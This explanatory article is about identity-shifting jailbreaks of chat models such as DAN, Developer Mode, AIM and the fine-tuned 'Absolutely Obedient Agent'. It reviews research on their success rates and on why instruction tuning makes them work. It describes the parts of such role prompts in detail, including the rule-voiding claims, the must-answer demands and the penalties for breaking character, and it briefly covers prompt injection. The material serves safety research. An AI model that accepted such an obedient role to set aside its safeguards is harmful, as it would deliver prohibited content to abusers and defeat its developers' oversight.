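# Identity-shifting jailbreaks: the "absolutely obedient agent" and why it works on instruction-tuned models

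## How chat models learn to follow instructions and to refuse

A jailbreak is a way to get a chat model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. An identity-shifting jailbreak does this by giving the model a new identity whose defining trait is obedience. Suppose someone asks a chat model to write a convincing scam letter, and it declines. In the prompt form of the jailbreak, they put a short text called a role prompt before the request, telling the model that it is no longer its usual assistant but a character with another name who carries out every order. The role prompt works only within that conversation and does not change the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output).

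The other form works through training. Several companies let customers train a model further on their own examples. The same person writes a few short conversations in which the model introduces itself under the new name, or does a harmless task while saying that it complies. These conversations are the identity-shifting data, and none of them mentions scams or anything else a moderator would object to. Yet after training on them, the model may well write the letter. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, using ten examples and an identity named the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" (AOA), which remains the best-known case. Both forms exploit how chat models learn to follow instructions and to refuse.

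### From predicting words to answering requests

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows this stage, notes that a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, because that extends the pattern. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the beginning of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it named George W. Bush and then produced text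 about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training from the Allen Institute for AI, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Instruction tuning produces most of that change in format. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good answer, and train the base model on the pairs. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but usually only the answer's tokens count, so it learns to write answers rather than requests. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became the standard, used about 10,000 such examples; Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them machine-written. The usual assistant is itself a role that the model learns from these examples, and Lambert describes it as a persona that a particular sequence of tokens triggers.

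Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then works on the quality of whole answers. People see two answers to the same request and mark the better one. From many such comparisons developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number. The usual assumption is that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their rewards:

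$$P(y_1 > y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The chat model now writes answers to a fresh set of requests, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The objective is to maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

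$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

Here *x* is the request, *y* the answer, π the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> the model as it was at the start. D<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the two models' probabilities for answers differ, and is zero when they agree. The developer sets β, which controls how heavily that difference is penalised. Suppose a change in behaviour would raise the average reward from 2 to 3 and D<sub>KL</sub> from 0 to 4. At a β of 0.1, the reward minus the penalty rises from 2 to 2.6 (3 − 0.4), so training favours the change. At a β of 0.5 it falls to 1 (3 − 2), so training does not. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a chat model trained to maximise the reward alone ends up exploiting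 the reward model's mistakes.

Models learn both helpfulness and refusal at this stage. Safety was one of the early popular uses of RLHF, and Lambert credits the method with making models both helpful and harmless. Raters who reward a full answer to a question about cooking also reward a polite refusal to a question about poisoning a neighbour, and the same weights have to produce both behaviours. Qi and colleagues note that the two aims often conflict. A refusal is an answer that training has made probable after certain kinds of request, and more training can change how probable it is. It can also make refusals too common. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices*, a guide for customers, warns that if 60% of the example answers decline when only 5% should, the resulting model will probably refuse far too often.

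Since InstructGPT, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and some now train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. The leading companies do not publish the full details of their training. But according to Lambert, every model trained with RLHF still goes through instruction tuning first.

### What the model reads in a conversation

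A chat has three kinds of text: a system prompt, then user messages and model answers in turn. Usually the application's developer writes the system prompt, and the user does not see it. It may give the date, correct an unwanted habit or set a role, such as Lambert's example of a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate.

The model receives all this as one sequence of tokens. A small program, the chat template, joins the pieces and puts special markers around each to show whose text it is. The last marker opens the assistant's turn, and the model predicts tokens from there until it produces an end marker. The developer's rules and a stranger's role prompt therefore arrive in the same sequence, and the model can distinguish them only by the markers and what training has taught it about them. OpenAI and other providers have since ranked the parts, placing their own instructions above the system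 message that a customer can write.

### Training a finished model further

In a fine-tuning service, a provider trains its model further on a customer's data without releasing the weights. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer picks a model, uploads a file of example conversations and chooses a training method. Minutes or hours later, a new model is ready under its own identifier. The file must hold at least ten examples, the number Qi and colleagues used for AOA.

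Customers have full control over the content of the examples but can change only a few training settings. In 2023 OpenAI let them set only the number of epochs, meaning complete passes through the examples. It later added the batch size (how many examples the model processes before each update of its weights) and a multiplier on the learning rate (how large each update is). Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists epochs, a learning rate multiplier and the size of the adapter, a small set of extra weights that the training adjusts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers fine-tuning of several of Amazon's Nova models.

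OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting them from all remaining customers. Customers can use their existing fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the underlying base models. Anyone with suitable hardware can still fine-tune models with public weights, such as Meta's Llama-2, without a provider monitoring the process.

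What fine-tuning does to the weights fits in one line. Each example consists of a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and the desired answer *a*. Training looks for a change Δθ to the existing weights θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Training adjusts the model to make the desired answers as probable as possible, given the system prompts and messages that precede them. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the loss is the sum of their negative logarithms. If the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three tokens of an answer, they add about 0.1, 0.7 and 2.3 to the loss. Nearly three quarters of the loss comes from the token the model found unlikely, so raising that token's probability can reduce the loss most.

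The formula has no term for whether an answer is harmful. It also has no counterpart to the β penalty, which kept the model close to its starting point during preference training. Instead, a modest learning rate and a short run limit the drift. Even a short run can change a model's behavior substantially. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on ten openly harmful examples, in batches of ten for five epochs. After these five weight updates, half of the model's answers to harmful requests were fully compliant. They concluded that current safety training makes "relatively surface-level changes to the model". Qi and some of the same colleagues later sharpened this idea into shallow safety alignment, the claim that safety training mainly changes the first few words of an answer. Lambert agrees that a few thousand examples can alter a model a good deal, but he rejects the broader view that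 all training after the base model is superficial, citing the reasoning skills that models now gain from reinforcement learning.

### How researchers measure success

Researchers test a jailbreak by sending the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counting how many it fulfils. Qi and colleagues built their list, HEx-PHI, from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. Its 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories, range from malware and fraud to political campaigning and tailored financial advice. They left out legal advice, medical diagnosis and high-risk government decisions because OpenAI's models mostly answered such requests despite the policy. The list therefore covers only the prohibitions that developers had tried to enforce through training.

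Reading thousands of answers by hand takes too long, so researchers use another language model as the judge. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the provider's policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide, and asked it to explain its reasoning and then give a score. A 1 means the model declined or changed the subject, and a 2 means it gave a warning or kept to generalities. A 3 means it engaged with the request without proper caution, and a 4 means it produced prohibited content but did not quite deliver what the user wanted. A 5 means it fulfilled the request completely. Qi and colleagues report the average score and a harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5. Most other papers report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge finds the model fulfilled, and each paper uses its own definition of "fulfilled".

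The average and the rate can point in opposite directions, as ten invented answers from each of two models show:

| | Scores | Average | Rate if only 5 counts | Rate if 4 or 5 counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | five 1s, five 5s | 3.0 | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | ten 4s | 4.0 | 0% | 100% |

Model B looks worse on the average, harmless on the strict rate and very unsafe on the lenient one. The measures also disagree in real data, though less sharply. Between two fine-tuning runs of GPT-3.5 Turbo that differed only in how many safety examples the researchers had mixed in, the average score rose from 3.00 to 3.06 while the harmfulness rate fell from 43.3% to 40.0%. Since a 5 requires a competent answer, the strict rate can fall either because a model has become safer or because training has damaged its abilities. Qi and colleagues suspect such damage in some of their longer runs.

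The choice of judge can affect the measured rate of harmful answers more than the choice of model. Qi and colleagues used five detectors to judge the same answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned for ten epochs on the AOA data. GPT-4 gave 87.3% of the answers a 5. A simple search for stock refusal phrases, which counts an answer as harmful if it finds none, flagged 83.9%. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 10.3%, and two classifiers of toxic language, Detoxify and Perspective, flagged 0.9% and 0.3% (one answer out of 330). These last three tools look mainly for offensive or explicit language, and calm instructions for fraud contain little of it. The phrase search was less close to GPT-4 on GPT-3.5 Turbo after harmless fine-tuning, where it flagged 44.6% of answers and GPT-4 flagged 31.8%. It flagged an article that was supposed to link vaccines to autism but in fact explained that no link exists,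 and it passed a guide to smuggling because the guide contained the word "illegal".

To check GPT-4's reliability as a judge, four of the paper's authors scored 400 answers themselves. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.54 for the exact score and 0.79 for whether an answer was harmful. GPT-4 is evidently better at telling a refusal from compliance than at telling a 4 from a 5, and the harmfulness rate depends on the finer distinction. The raters were not wholly independent of GPT-4, because its reasoning had helped them settle three of their seven serious disagreements in a practice round.

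Results also depend on the test set. A model that refused everything except requests for financial advice would fulfil 9% of the requests in HEx-PHI, where these make up one category in eleven, but 50% of a list in which they make up half. Real models are uneven too. After fine-tuning on harmless data, both GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 complied more often with harmful requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with those on other subjects. Results also vary with the prompt used in the test, which moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate between 0% and 5.5% before any fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues therefore used the same system prompt in training and in testing, including for the original model, so that any change in the rate would come from the fine-tuning alone.

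## Prompts that give the model an obedient role

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within six weeks its users were sharing a prompt that turned it into DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a character who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. In *Do Anything Now*, a study of jailbreak prompts posted online, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) date the earliest copy they found to 8 January 2023, on Reddit. Developer Mode, a prompt in which the user claims to have switched on an unrestricted mode, appeared a month later. Prompts related to AIM, an "always intelligent Machiavellian" character, followed in March.

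Most people who shared these prompts were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that posted a jailbreak prompt, nearly four in five did so only once. But 28 accounts kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The most active account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days, and adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard when those models were released.

### The parts of a role prompt

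Role prompts tend to reuse the same few parts, beginning with a new name. Refusing is part of the usual assistant's role, and the new name is meant to make the model write as a different character, who may never refuse a request in the developer's training examples.

The prompt then tells the model that its old identity and rules no longer apply. DAN prompts repeatedly say that DAN doesn't have to follow those rules, and Shen and colleagues found that these statements were among the most common phrases across the variants. Other prompts tell the model to ignore everything it was told earlier, or claim that the user has special access. Such a claim doesn't change the user's actual permissions, and it works only if the model treats it as true.

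The prompt then requires the character to answer every request, and some versions require it to make up an answer when it does not know one. Refusing would break an instruction, so the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to avoid harm. Researchers call these competing objectives. Requiring an answer also makes the answers less reliable, because the model may invent content.

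Many prompts also specify the form of the answer. Developer Mode asks for two answers to each request, one from the normal assistant and one from the unrestricted character. The model can refuse in the first and still comply in the second. In one group of variants, the second character must always contradict the first. Some prompts also require the answer to start with a set label or opening, so the model writes those words before any of the content.

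Finally, the prompt pressures the model to stay in character. Some versions of DAN give the character a stock of points and take some away for every refusal. In others, the user warns that they will point out any lapse and that the character must then correct itself. The model can't use the points, but the threat adds to the text that presents refusal as a mistake.

It is unclear how much each part of these prompts contributes. Jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, and the Developer Mode group averaged 934. But longer prompts were not reliably more successful. Among the prompts Shen and colleagues tested, the correlation between length and success was only 0.156, which could easily be chance (p = 0.257).

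### Obedient agents, villains and ordinary characters

DAN and the "Absolutely Obedient Agent" of Qi and colleagues have no particular values and are supposed to do what the user wants, whether that is writing a scam letter or a cake recipe. Other prompts cast the model as a villain. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes one called Evil Confidant, in which the model plays a malicious character who gives unethical advice. AIM combines the two approaches, because its character is a schemer and the prompt also overrides the safety rules.

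Shen and colleagues used the toxicity classifier Perspective to compare the answers that different groups of prompts produced. Only 0.01% of the answers to the prompts most closely related to DAN were toxic, compared with more than 22% for a group of prompts that demanded profanity in every sentence.

A character with its own purposes may refuse things that the ordinary assistant would do. GPT-3.5 readily wrote political campaign emails when asked plainly, but it declined under one jailbreak prompt because the character it was playing existed to satisfy men's desires and had no interest in campaigns. This kind of mismatch helps explain why GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of plain questions about political lobbying but only 89.6% of those with a jailbreak prompt.

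Most role-play prompts are not jailbreaks. One public collection that Shen and colleagues searched held 166 prompts for roles such as translator, storyteller and Linux terminal, and only two were jailbreaks. A role can also make a model refuse more attacks. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" role raised the share of attacks refused on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 53.2% to 70.9%. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), attacks succeeded 14% of the time without a role, and 15 role prompts that users had shared changed that rate by between −10 and +50 percentage points. The same persona could have quite different effects depending on the model and the attack.

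Role prompts are hard to filter by subject. When Shen and colleagues mapped all their prompts by meaning, most of the jailbreaks were close to ordinary prompts for games and stories, many of which also ask the model to play a character.

### The prompts of 2023 and how often they worked

Shen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts, posted between December 2022 and December 2023, from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. They counted 1,405 of the prompts (9.3%) as jailbreaks, relying mainly on users' labels. To check those labels, three people independently classified 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement was almost perfect, at 0.925.

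The researchers then grouped jailbreaks with similar wording and found 131 families, most of them tiny. From each of the 11 families with at least nine members, they took five prompts: the earliest, the latest, the most typical and two at random. They combined these 55 prompts with 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 uses that OpenAI prohibited, and tested every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 samples. A response counted as a success if it answered the question. Explaining what a botnet is, for example, did not count as an answer to how to build one.

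They ran this test on six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Google's PaLM2, and the smaller open models ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna.

| Model | Plain questions | Average jailbreak prompt | Most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
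| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

The high rates for plain questions are partly due to the choice of topics. Besides crime and malware, the 13 uses include lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, which most of the models helped with freely. An average over all 13 therefore understates how much the jailbreak prompts changed the results on topics the models did refuse. GPT-3.5 answered 0.7% of plain questions about fraud and 63.2% with a jailbreak prompt. For illegal activity, the rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7%. Dolly, which had no preference training, rarely refused even without a jailbreak prompt.

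These figures cover jailbreak prompts in general, and not every family assigns an obedient role. Some present the conversation as exempt from the usual rules, or replace the developer's guidelines with new ones. But the Developer Mode family was among the strongest, and its best prompt succeeded 99.4% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 98.9% on GPT-4.

One of the most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days, though this doesn't show how long it worked. Shen and colleagues tested how well jailbreaks held up over time by running the same 55 prompts on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version, where the best prompt reached 47.7%. The average for less popular jailbreaks, which the researchers sampled separately, fell from 64.4% to 16.2%, although three of them still worked more than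 80% of the time.

The success rate on plain questions stayed at about 41% throughout, so OpenAI had evidently not just made the model stricter about harmful subjects. The November version even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that an undisclosed safeguard recognised the jailbreak itself. This safeguard seems to have depended heavily on wording, since reworded versions of the same prompts had average success rates between 27% and 39%. The drop in November therefore shows that OpenAI had learned to block a set of well-known prompts, but GPT-3.5 may still have accepted obedient roles.

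### The same prompts on later models

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried Developer Mode, DAN and AIM on six models of different ages. They used 100 harmful requests, allowed five attempts at each, and counted a request as fulfilled if any attempt succeeded. They also allowed five attempts at each request without a jailbreak prompt.

| | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
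|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 58% | 4% | 16% | 46% | 7% | 5% |
| Developer Mode | 99% | 9% | 59% | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| DAN | 95% | 8% | 57% | 33% | 0% | 1% |
| AIM | 100% | 5% | 33% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, adding a famous role prompt worked less well than simply asking. Luo and Han think this is probably because safety training against fixed personas has made the prompt itself a warning sign. Their explanation is consistent with one version of GPT-3.5 refusing to do sums. However, Llama 2 resisted all three prompts while the newer Llama 3 was much more vulnerable to them, so a model's age alone does not explain the pattern.

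The two most resistant models were easier to jailbreak with other methods. When allowed more attempts (36), the strongest attack that disguised the request succeeded for 98% of requests on GPT-4o and 60% on Claude Sonnet 4. The near-zero rates apply to three texts that had been public for years.

### Persona prompts from automated searches

By 2025 researchers were using programs to find role prompts. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started from descriptions of characters in novels and films and searched for personas under which GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o refused least often. These personas describe a personality but, unlike DAN, don't include an explicit duty to obey.

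A low refusal rate is weak evidence that a role prompt has worked. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, adding the persona cut refusals from 98.7% to 1.3% on GPT-4o-mini and from 99.2% to 0.8% on GPT-4o. But the share of answers that a judge found harmful rose only from 4.8% to 5.0% on GPT-4o-mini and from 3.7% to 4.4% on GPT-4o. With the persona, the models mostly gave evasive or harmless answers instead of refusing. Without it, some answers counted as both refusals and harmful (the two rates for GPT-4o-mini add up to 103.5%), because they began by declining and then gave the information anyway.

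The persona mattered more when combined with other jailbreak methods. Adding it raised one method's success rate on GPT-4o from 54.6% to 71.2%. Most other combinations improved too, but on a second set of requests, adding the persona lowered another method's success rate on the same model from 43.1% to 40.7%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the persona makes the model less likely to refuse, while the other method elicits the harmful content.

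The later paper *Disentangling Intent from Role* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects from personas alone. It ran the same kind of search on two small open models, as a baseline for work on training models to make the same safety decisions under any persona. On one set of harmful requests, personas from the baseline search raised the success rate from 1.5% to 82.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.7% to 74.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. With personas from the paper's own search, the rates were 92.8% and 76.2%. The effect was smaller on another set, WildGuardTest, where the baseline search raised the rate from 6.3% to 24.5% on Qwen and from 2.6% to 23.1% on Llama.

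The two studies overlap only in testing Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench, and their results there differ sharply. Zhang and colleagues measured a rise from 4.6% to 5.6%, while Li and colleagues measured one from 0.8% to 43.2%. One reason may be that Zhang and colleagues used a persona found on GPT-4o-mini, whereas Li and colleagues searched for theirs on Llama itself. The studies also used different judges, which may score an answer differently when it plays along but provides little information. The high rates come from models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, so they are not reliable estimates for the leading commercial models.

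### What the evaluations of 2026 measure

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are no longer their makers' leading models. Some of the 2026 evaluations described here include newer systems, but they either group role prompts with other techniques or test them for something narrower, so none of them gives a general success rate for an obedient role on a current flagship model.

The broadest study, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* by Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), covers eight models, all with public weights. Across eleven attacks, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65%. Role-play and template prompts were one of the two most effective categories. In the three models with up to 31 billion parameters, the unsafe share rose by about 21 percentage points, but three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and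 colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that those three models recognise the jailbreak and refuse it whatever it asks for, or that they fail to understand the altered request.

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in a survey with its own experiments, warn that refusing plain harmful requests doesn't show that a model can resist jailbreaks. The small open models they tested fulfilled fewer than 4% of plain harmful requests, but nine kinds of attack succeeded 34% of the time on average against an agent without added defences. They did not report a separate rate for role prompts.

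For closed models, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compared four families of attack on recent versions of Claude. Fixed templates, the family closest to a role prompt copied from a website, were the weakest. The strongest, an automated search that adapts to the model's answers, succeeded in 5% to 9% of attempts. *SHAPE* (2026), a study of AI tutors, found role-play generally more effective than four other simple techniques on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 models. But it measured safety in an educational setting, so a failure there does not necessarily mean the model would help with a crime.

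## Why instruction-following training makes the role persuasive

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the best-known explanation of why role prompts work. It proposes that safety training fails in two ways, called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are mostly compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. The model must then either produce harmful content or disobey an instruction that its training would normally reward it for following.

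Mismatched generalisation arises because the text used to train the base model is far larger and more varied than the examples used for safety training. The model therefore has abilities that its safety training never covered. For example, large models learn from the web to read Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. If no safety example used Base64, the model may decode and answer a request that it would refuse in English.

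### The experiments of 2023

Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, both plainly and with each of 29 attacks. The requests came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing. The researchers read the answers themselves and counted an attack as successful if the answer addressed the request, whatever its quality. Without an attack, GPT-4 answered one of the 32 requests and Claude answered none.

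To test the competing-objectives explanation, the researchers changed one part of each attack and kept the rest. One attack told the model to begin its answer with an eager opening. It succeeded on 7 of the 32 requests with GPT-4, but on only 2 when the required opening was a neutral greeting. Another attack forbade the usual wording of a refusal. It succeeded on 8 requests, but on none when the researchers reversed its rules. Extra instructions alone therefore had little effect, and the result depended on what they demanded. But the numbers are small, and the eager opening never worked on Claude.

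The evidence for mismatched generalisation came from comparing models. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, the attack succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude. On GPT-3.5 Turbo it succeeded only 3% of the time, and 91% of the responses were unclear, mostly because the model could not read Base64. GPT-4 could read it but had not learned to reliably refuse harmful requests written in it.

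Attacks that combined several techniques were the strongest. The best one succeeded on 94% of the requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. On 317 further requests, which the researchers had not seen while designing their attacks, it reached 93% and 87%.

The role prompts among the attacks came from a website where users voted for their favourites:

| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
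| Plain request | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| AIM | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Developer Mode | 78% | 53% | 0% |
| Developer Mode with a rant | 97% | 50% | 9% |

Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. Claude refused even a harmless control request under these prompts, so it had apparently learned to reject the prompt itself, whatever the request. This did not protect it from other kinds of attack, at least one of which worked for each of the 32 requests.

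OpenAI and Anthropic had not published the models' weights or training data, so Wei and colleagues could not examine the causes directly. They call their results "indirect confirmation" of the two failure modes. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the account a prominent hypothesis, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses it as the starting point for new experiments.

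### From accepting a role to answering the request

Developers want their models to play roles such as a translator, an interviewer or a pirate when a customer asks. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a broad evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, lists setting a tone or a role among the uses that better instruction-following made possible. A request to play an agent who always obeys has much the same form and contains nothing harmful in itself, so training favours going along with it.

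The role then changes what counts as following instructions. When the usual assistant declines to write a scam letter, it gives the kind of answer that raters rewarded. If the character's defining trait is obedience, the same refusal violates an earlier instruction. It is also an unlikely continuation of the text, since characters in stories and scripts mostly behave as described. Instruction tuning and the original training on text now both favour compliance, so only safety training pushes the model to refuse.

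According to Wei and colleagues, DAN's many rules for playing the character exploit the model's instruction-following, and the label that must open each answer exploits its training to continue text, because a refusal rarely follows such an opening.

To refuse anyway, the model needs a reliable rule for which instructions take priority. Models in 2023 had at best a rough one. The malicious character Evil Confidant failed on all 32 requests when Wei and colleagues put it in a user message to GPT-4, but succeeded on 53% when they put it in the system prompt. GPT-4 evidently gave more weight to the system prompt, but it did not reliably put its safety training above either. Developers have since trained models on explicitly ranked instructions.

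Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not remove the conflict, because it is built into the training objective. InstructGPT's preference training penalized drift from the starting model and rewarded predicting ordinary text, and training has to trade refusals off against both. Claude's near-complete resistance to role prompts shows that developers can still resolve the conflict for a familiar kind of prompt, though Claude also refused harmless requests.

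Mismatched generalisation may also contribute. If most safety examples show the usual assistant refusing in its own voice, the model may have learned little about refusing while playing another role. But a role prompt usually leaves the harmful request in plain language, so competing objectives are the more natural explanation.

None of these experiments tests the character separately from the instructions that come with it. *DecodingTrust* comes closest, with 33 system prompts meant to make GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce toxic text. Direct instructions worked better on average than role-play, which the researchers suggest may be because long, intricate prompts are harder for a model to follow. But the most effective prompt gave the model both a character and direct instructions to be offensive. Much of a role prompt's effect may therefore come from its direct instructions, although the role may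 matter more for advice on fraud than for toxic language, which a user can simply tell a model to produce.

### Why a base model is a different case

A base model has little tendency to refuse that a role prompt could remove, and it does not reliably follow instructions. Given a role prompt, it may answer in character, or it may continue the text with more rules or a reader's comment. It can produce harmful text without being given an obedient identity.

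Wang, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with three sizes of GPT-3 that had no instruction tuning. They gave each model 1,200 openings likely to lead to toxic text and sampled 25 continuations of each. The table shows how often the models produced toxic text:

| | Toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, all three sizes | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, ordinary system prompt | 32% |
| GPT-4, ordinary system prompt | 31% |
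| GPT-3.5, adversarial system prompt | 98% |
| GPT-4, adversarial system prompt | 100% |

On this measure, the adversarial prompt removed nearly all of the difference between the older and newer models. However, GPT-3 and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides instruction tuning, so the comparison cannot show how much of that difference came from the tuning. A similar rate also does not mean that the prompt turned GPT-4 back into a base model, since GPT-4 was still following instructions when it produced the toxic text.

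Dolly falls between the two cases because it had instruction tuning but no preference training. It rarely refused plain questions in the tests by Shen and colleagues, so jailbreak prompts had few refusals to overcome. A role prompt makes the most difference to a model that has learned both to follow instructions and to refuse.

### Whether better instruction-followers are easier to jailbreak

If instruction-following makes role prompts work, the models best at following instructions might also be the most susceptible. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) states this explicitly, on the grounds that bigger models follow instructions better.

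The main early evidence was the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *DecodingTrust*. When the system prompt told the models to be biased against a particular group, rather than only permitting offensive statements, their rate of agreement with stereotypes rose by 35 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 54 for GPT-4. GPT-4 also produced more toxic text under the adversarial prompts. *DecodingTrust* offers a possible explanation, that GPT-4 follows misleading instructions more precisely, but this is an inference it did not test separately.

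Other comparisons of the same two models gave different results. Role prompts worked less well on GPT-4 in *Jailbroken*, and *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) found GPT-4 more resistant in every category it tested. Shen and colleagues measured the same average for both. Prompt position doesn't explain the difference, because Evil Confidant also worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo (88%) than on GPT-4 (53%) when it was placed in the system prompt. The kind of request may matter more. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 answered requests for prohibited content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but GPT-4's safety training may have done less to stop it from agreeing with a stereotype when told to.

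#### Evidence from prompt injection

Studies of prompt injection test the link with instruction-following more directly. These attacks hide an instruction in text the model is only supposed to read, such as a web page. The hidden instruction is often harmless, so refusal training has little effect and the test mainly measures which instruction the model follows.

Some of these studies support the claim. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) compared three Llama 3 models and found that the best instruction-follower had the highest attack success rate on every benchmark. The paper calls this a proxy study because the team could not itself train models of different sizes on the same data. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) tested models that sort documents by relevance and found that larger Gemma-3 models were fairly consistently more vulnerable, but the pattern for Qwen-3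 was irregular.

*Inverse Scaling* (2023) found that many series of models first improved on a prompt injection task as they grew, then got worse. Scores were based on the probability each model gave to the correct answer, so a larger model could score worse just by being more confident in the same mistake.

Other results show no such trend. In *Evaluating the Instruction-Following Robustness of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) inserted a second question into search results and checked which question eight models answered. Zephyr-7B scored 90.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of general instruction-following, and was the least robust of the eight. Claude 2 scored about the same, 91.4%, and was one of the two most robust. In *Readable Before Actionable* (2026), attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model and 42.5% on a compressed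 14-billion-parameter one. They succeeded only 27.1% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, which did the ordinary task about as well.

#### Evidence from jailbreaks

Comparisons of jailbreak success by model size conflict too. *HarmBench* (2024) tested six families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no correlation between size and robustness within a family. It found large differences between families, which it attributes to training data and methods. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) found larger models more vulnerable, by about 8 to 12 percentage points depending on the test set. It attributes this to their better instruction-following, but its attack also relies on reasoning, which improves with size. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), larger models generally took more effort to jailbreak. An automated search needed about 2 rounds on average for the smallest Qwen2.5 model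 and 56 for the largest, although it eventually succeeded on all 40 models tested.

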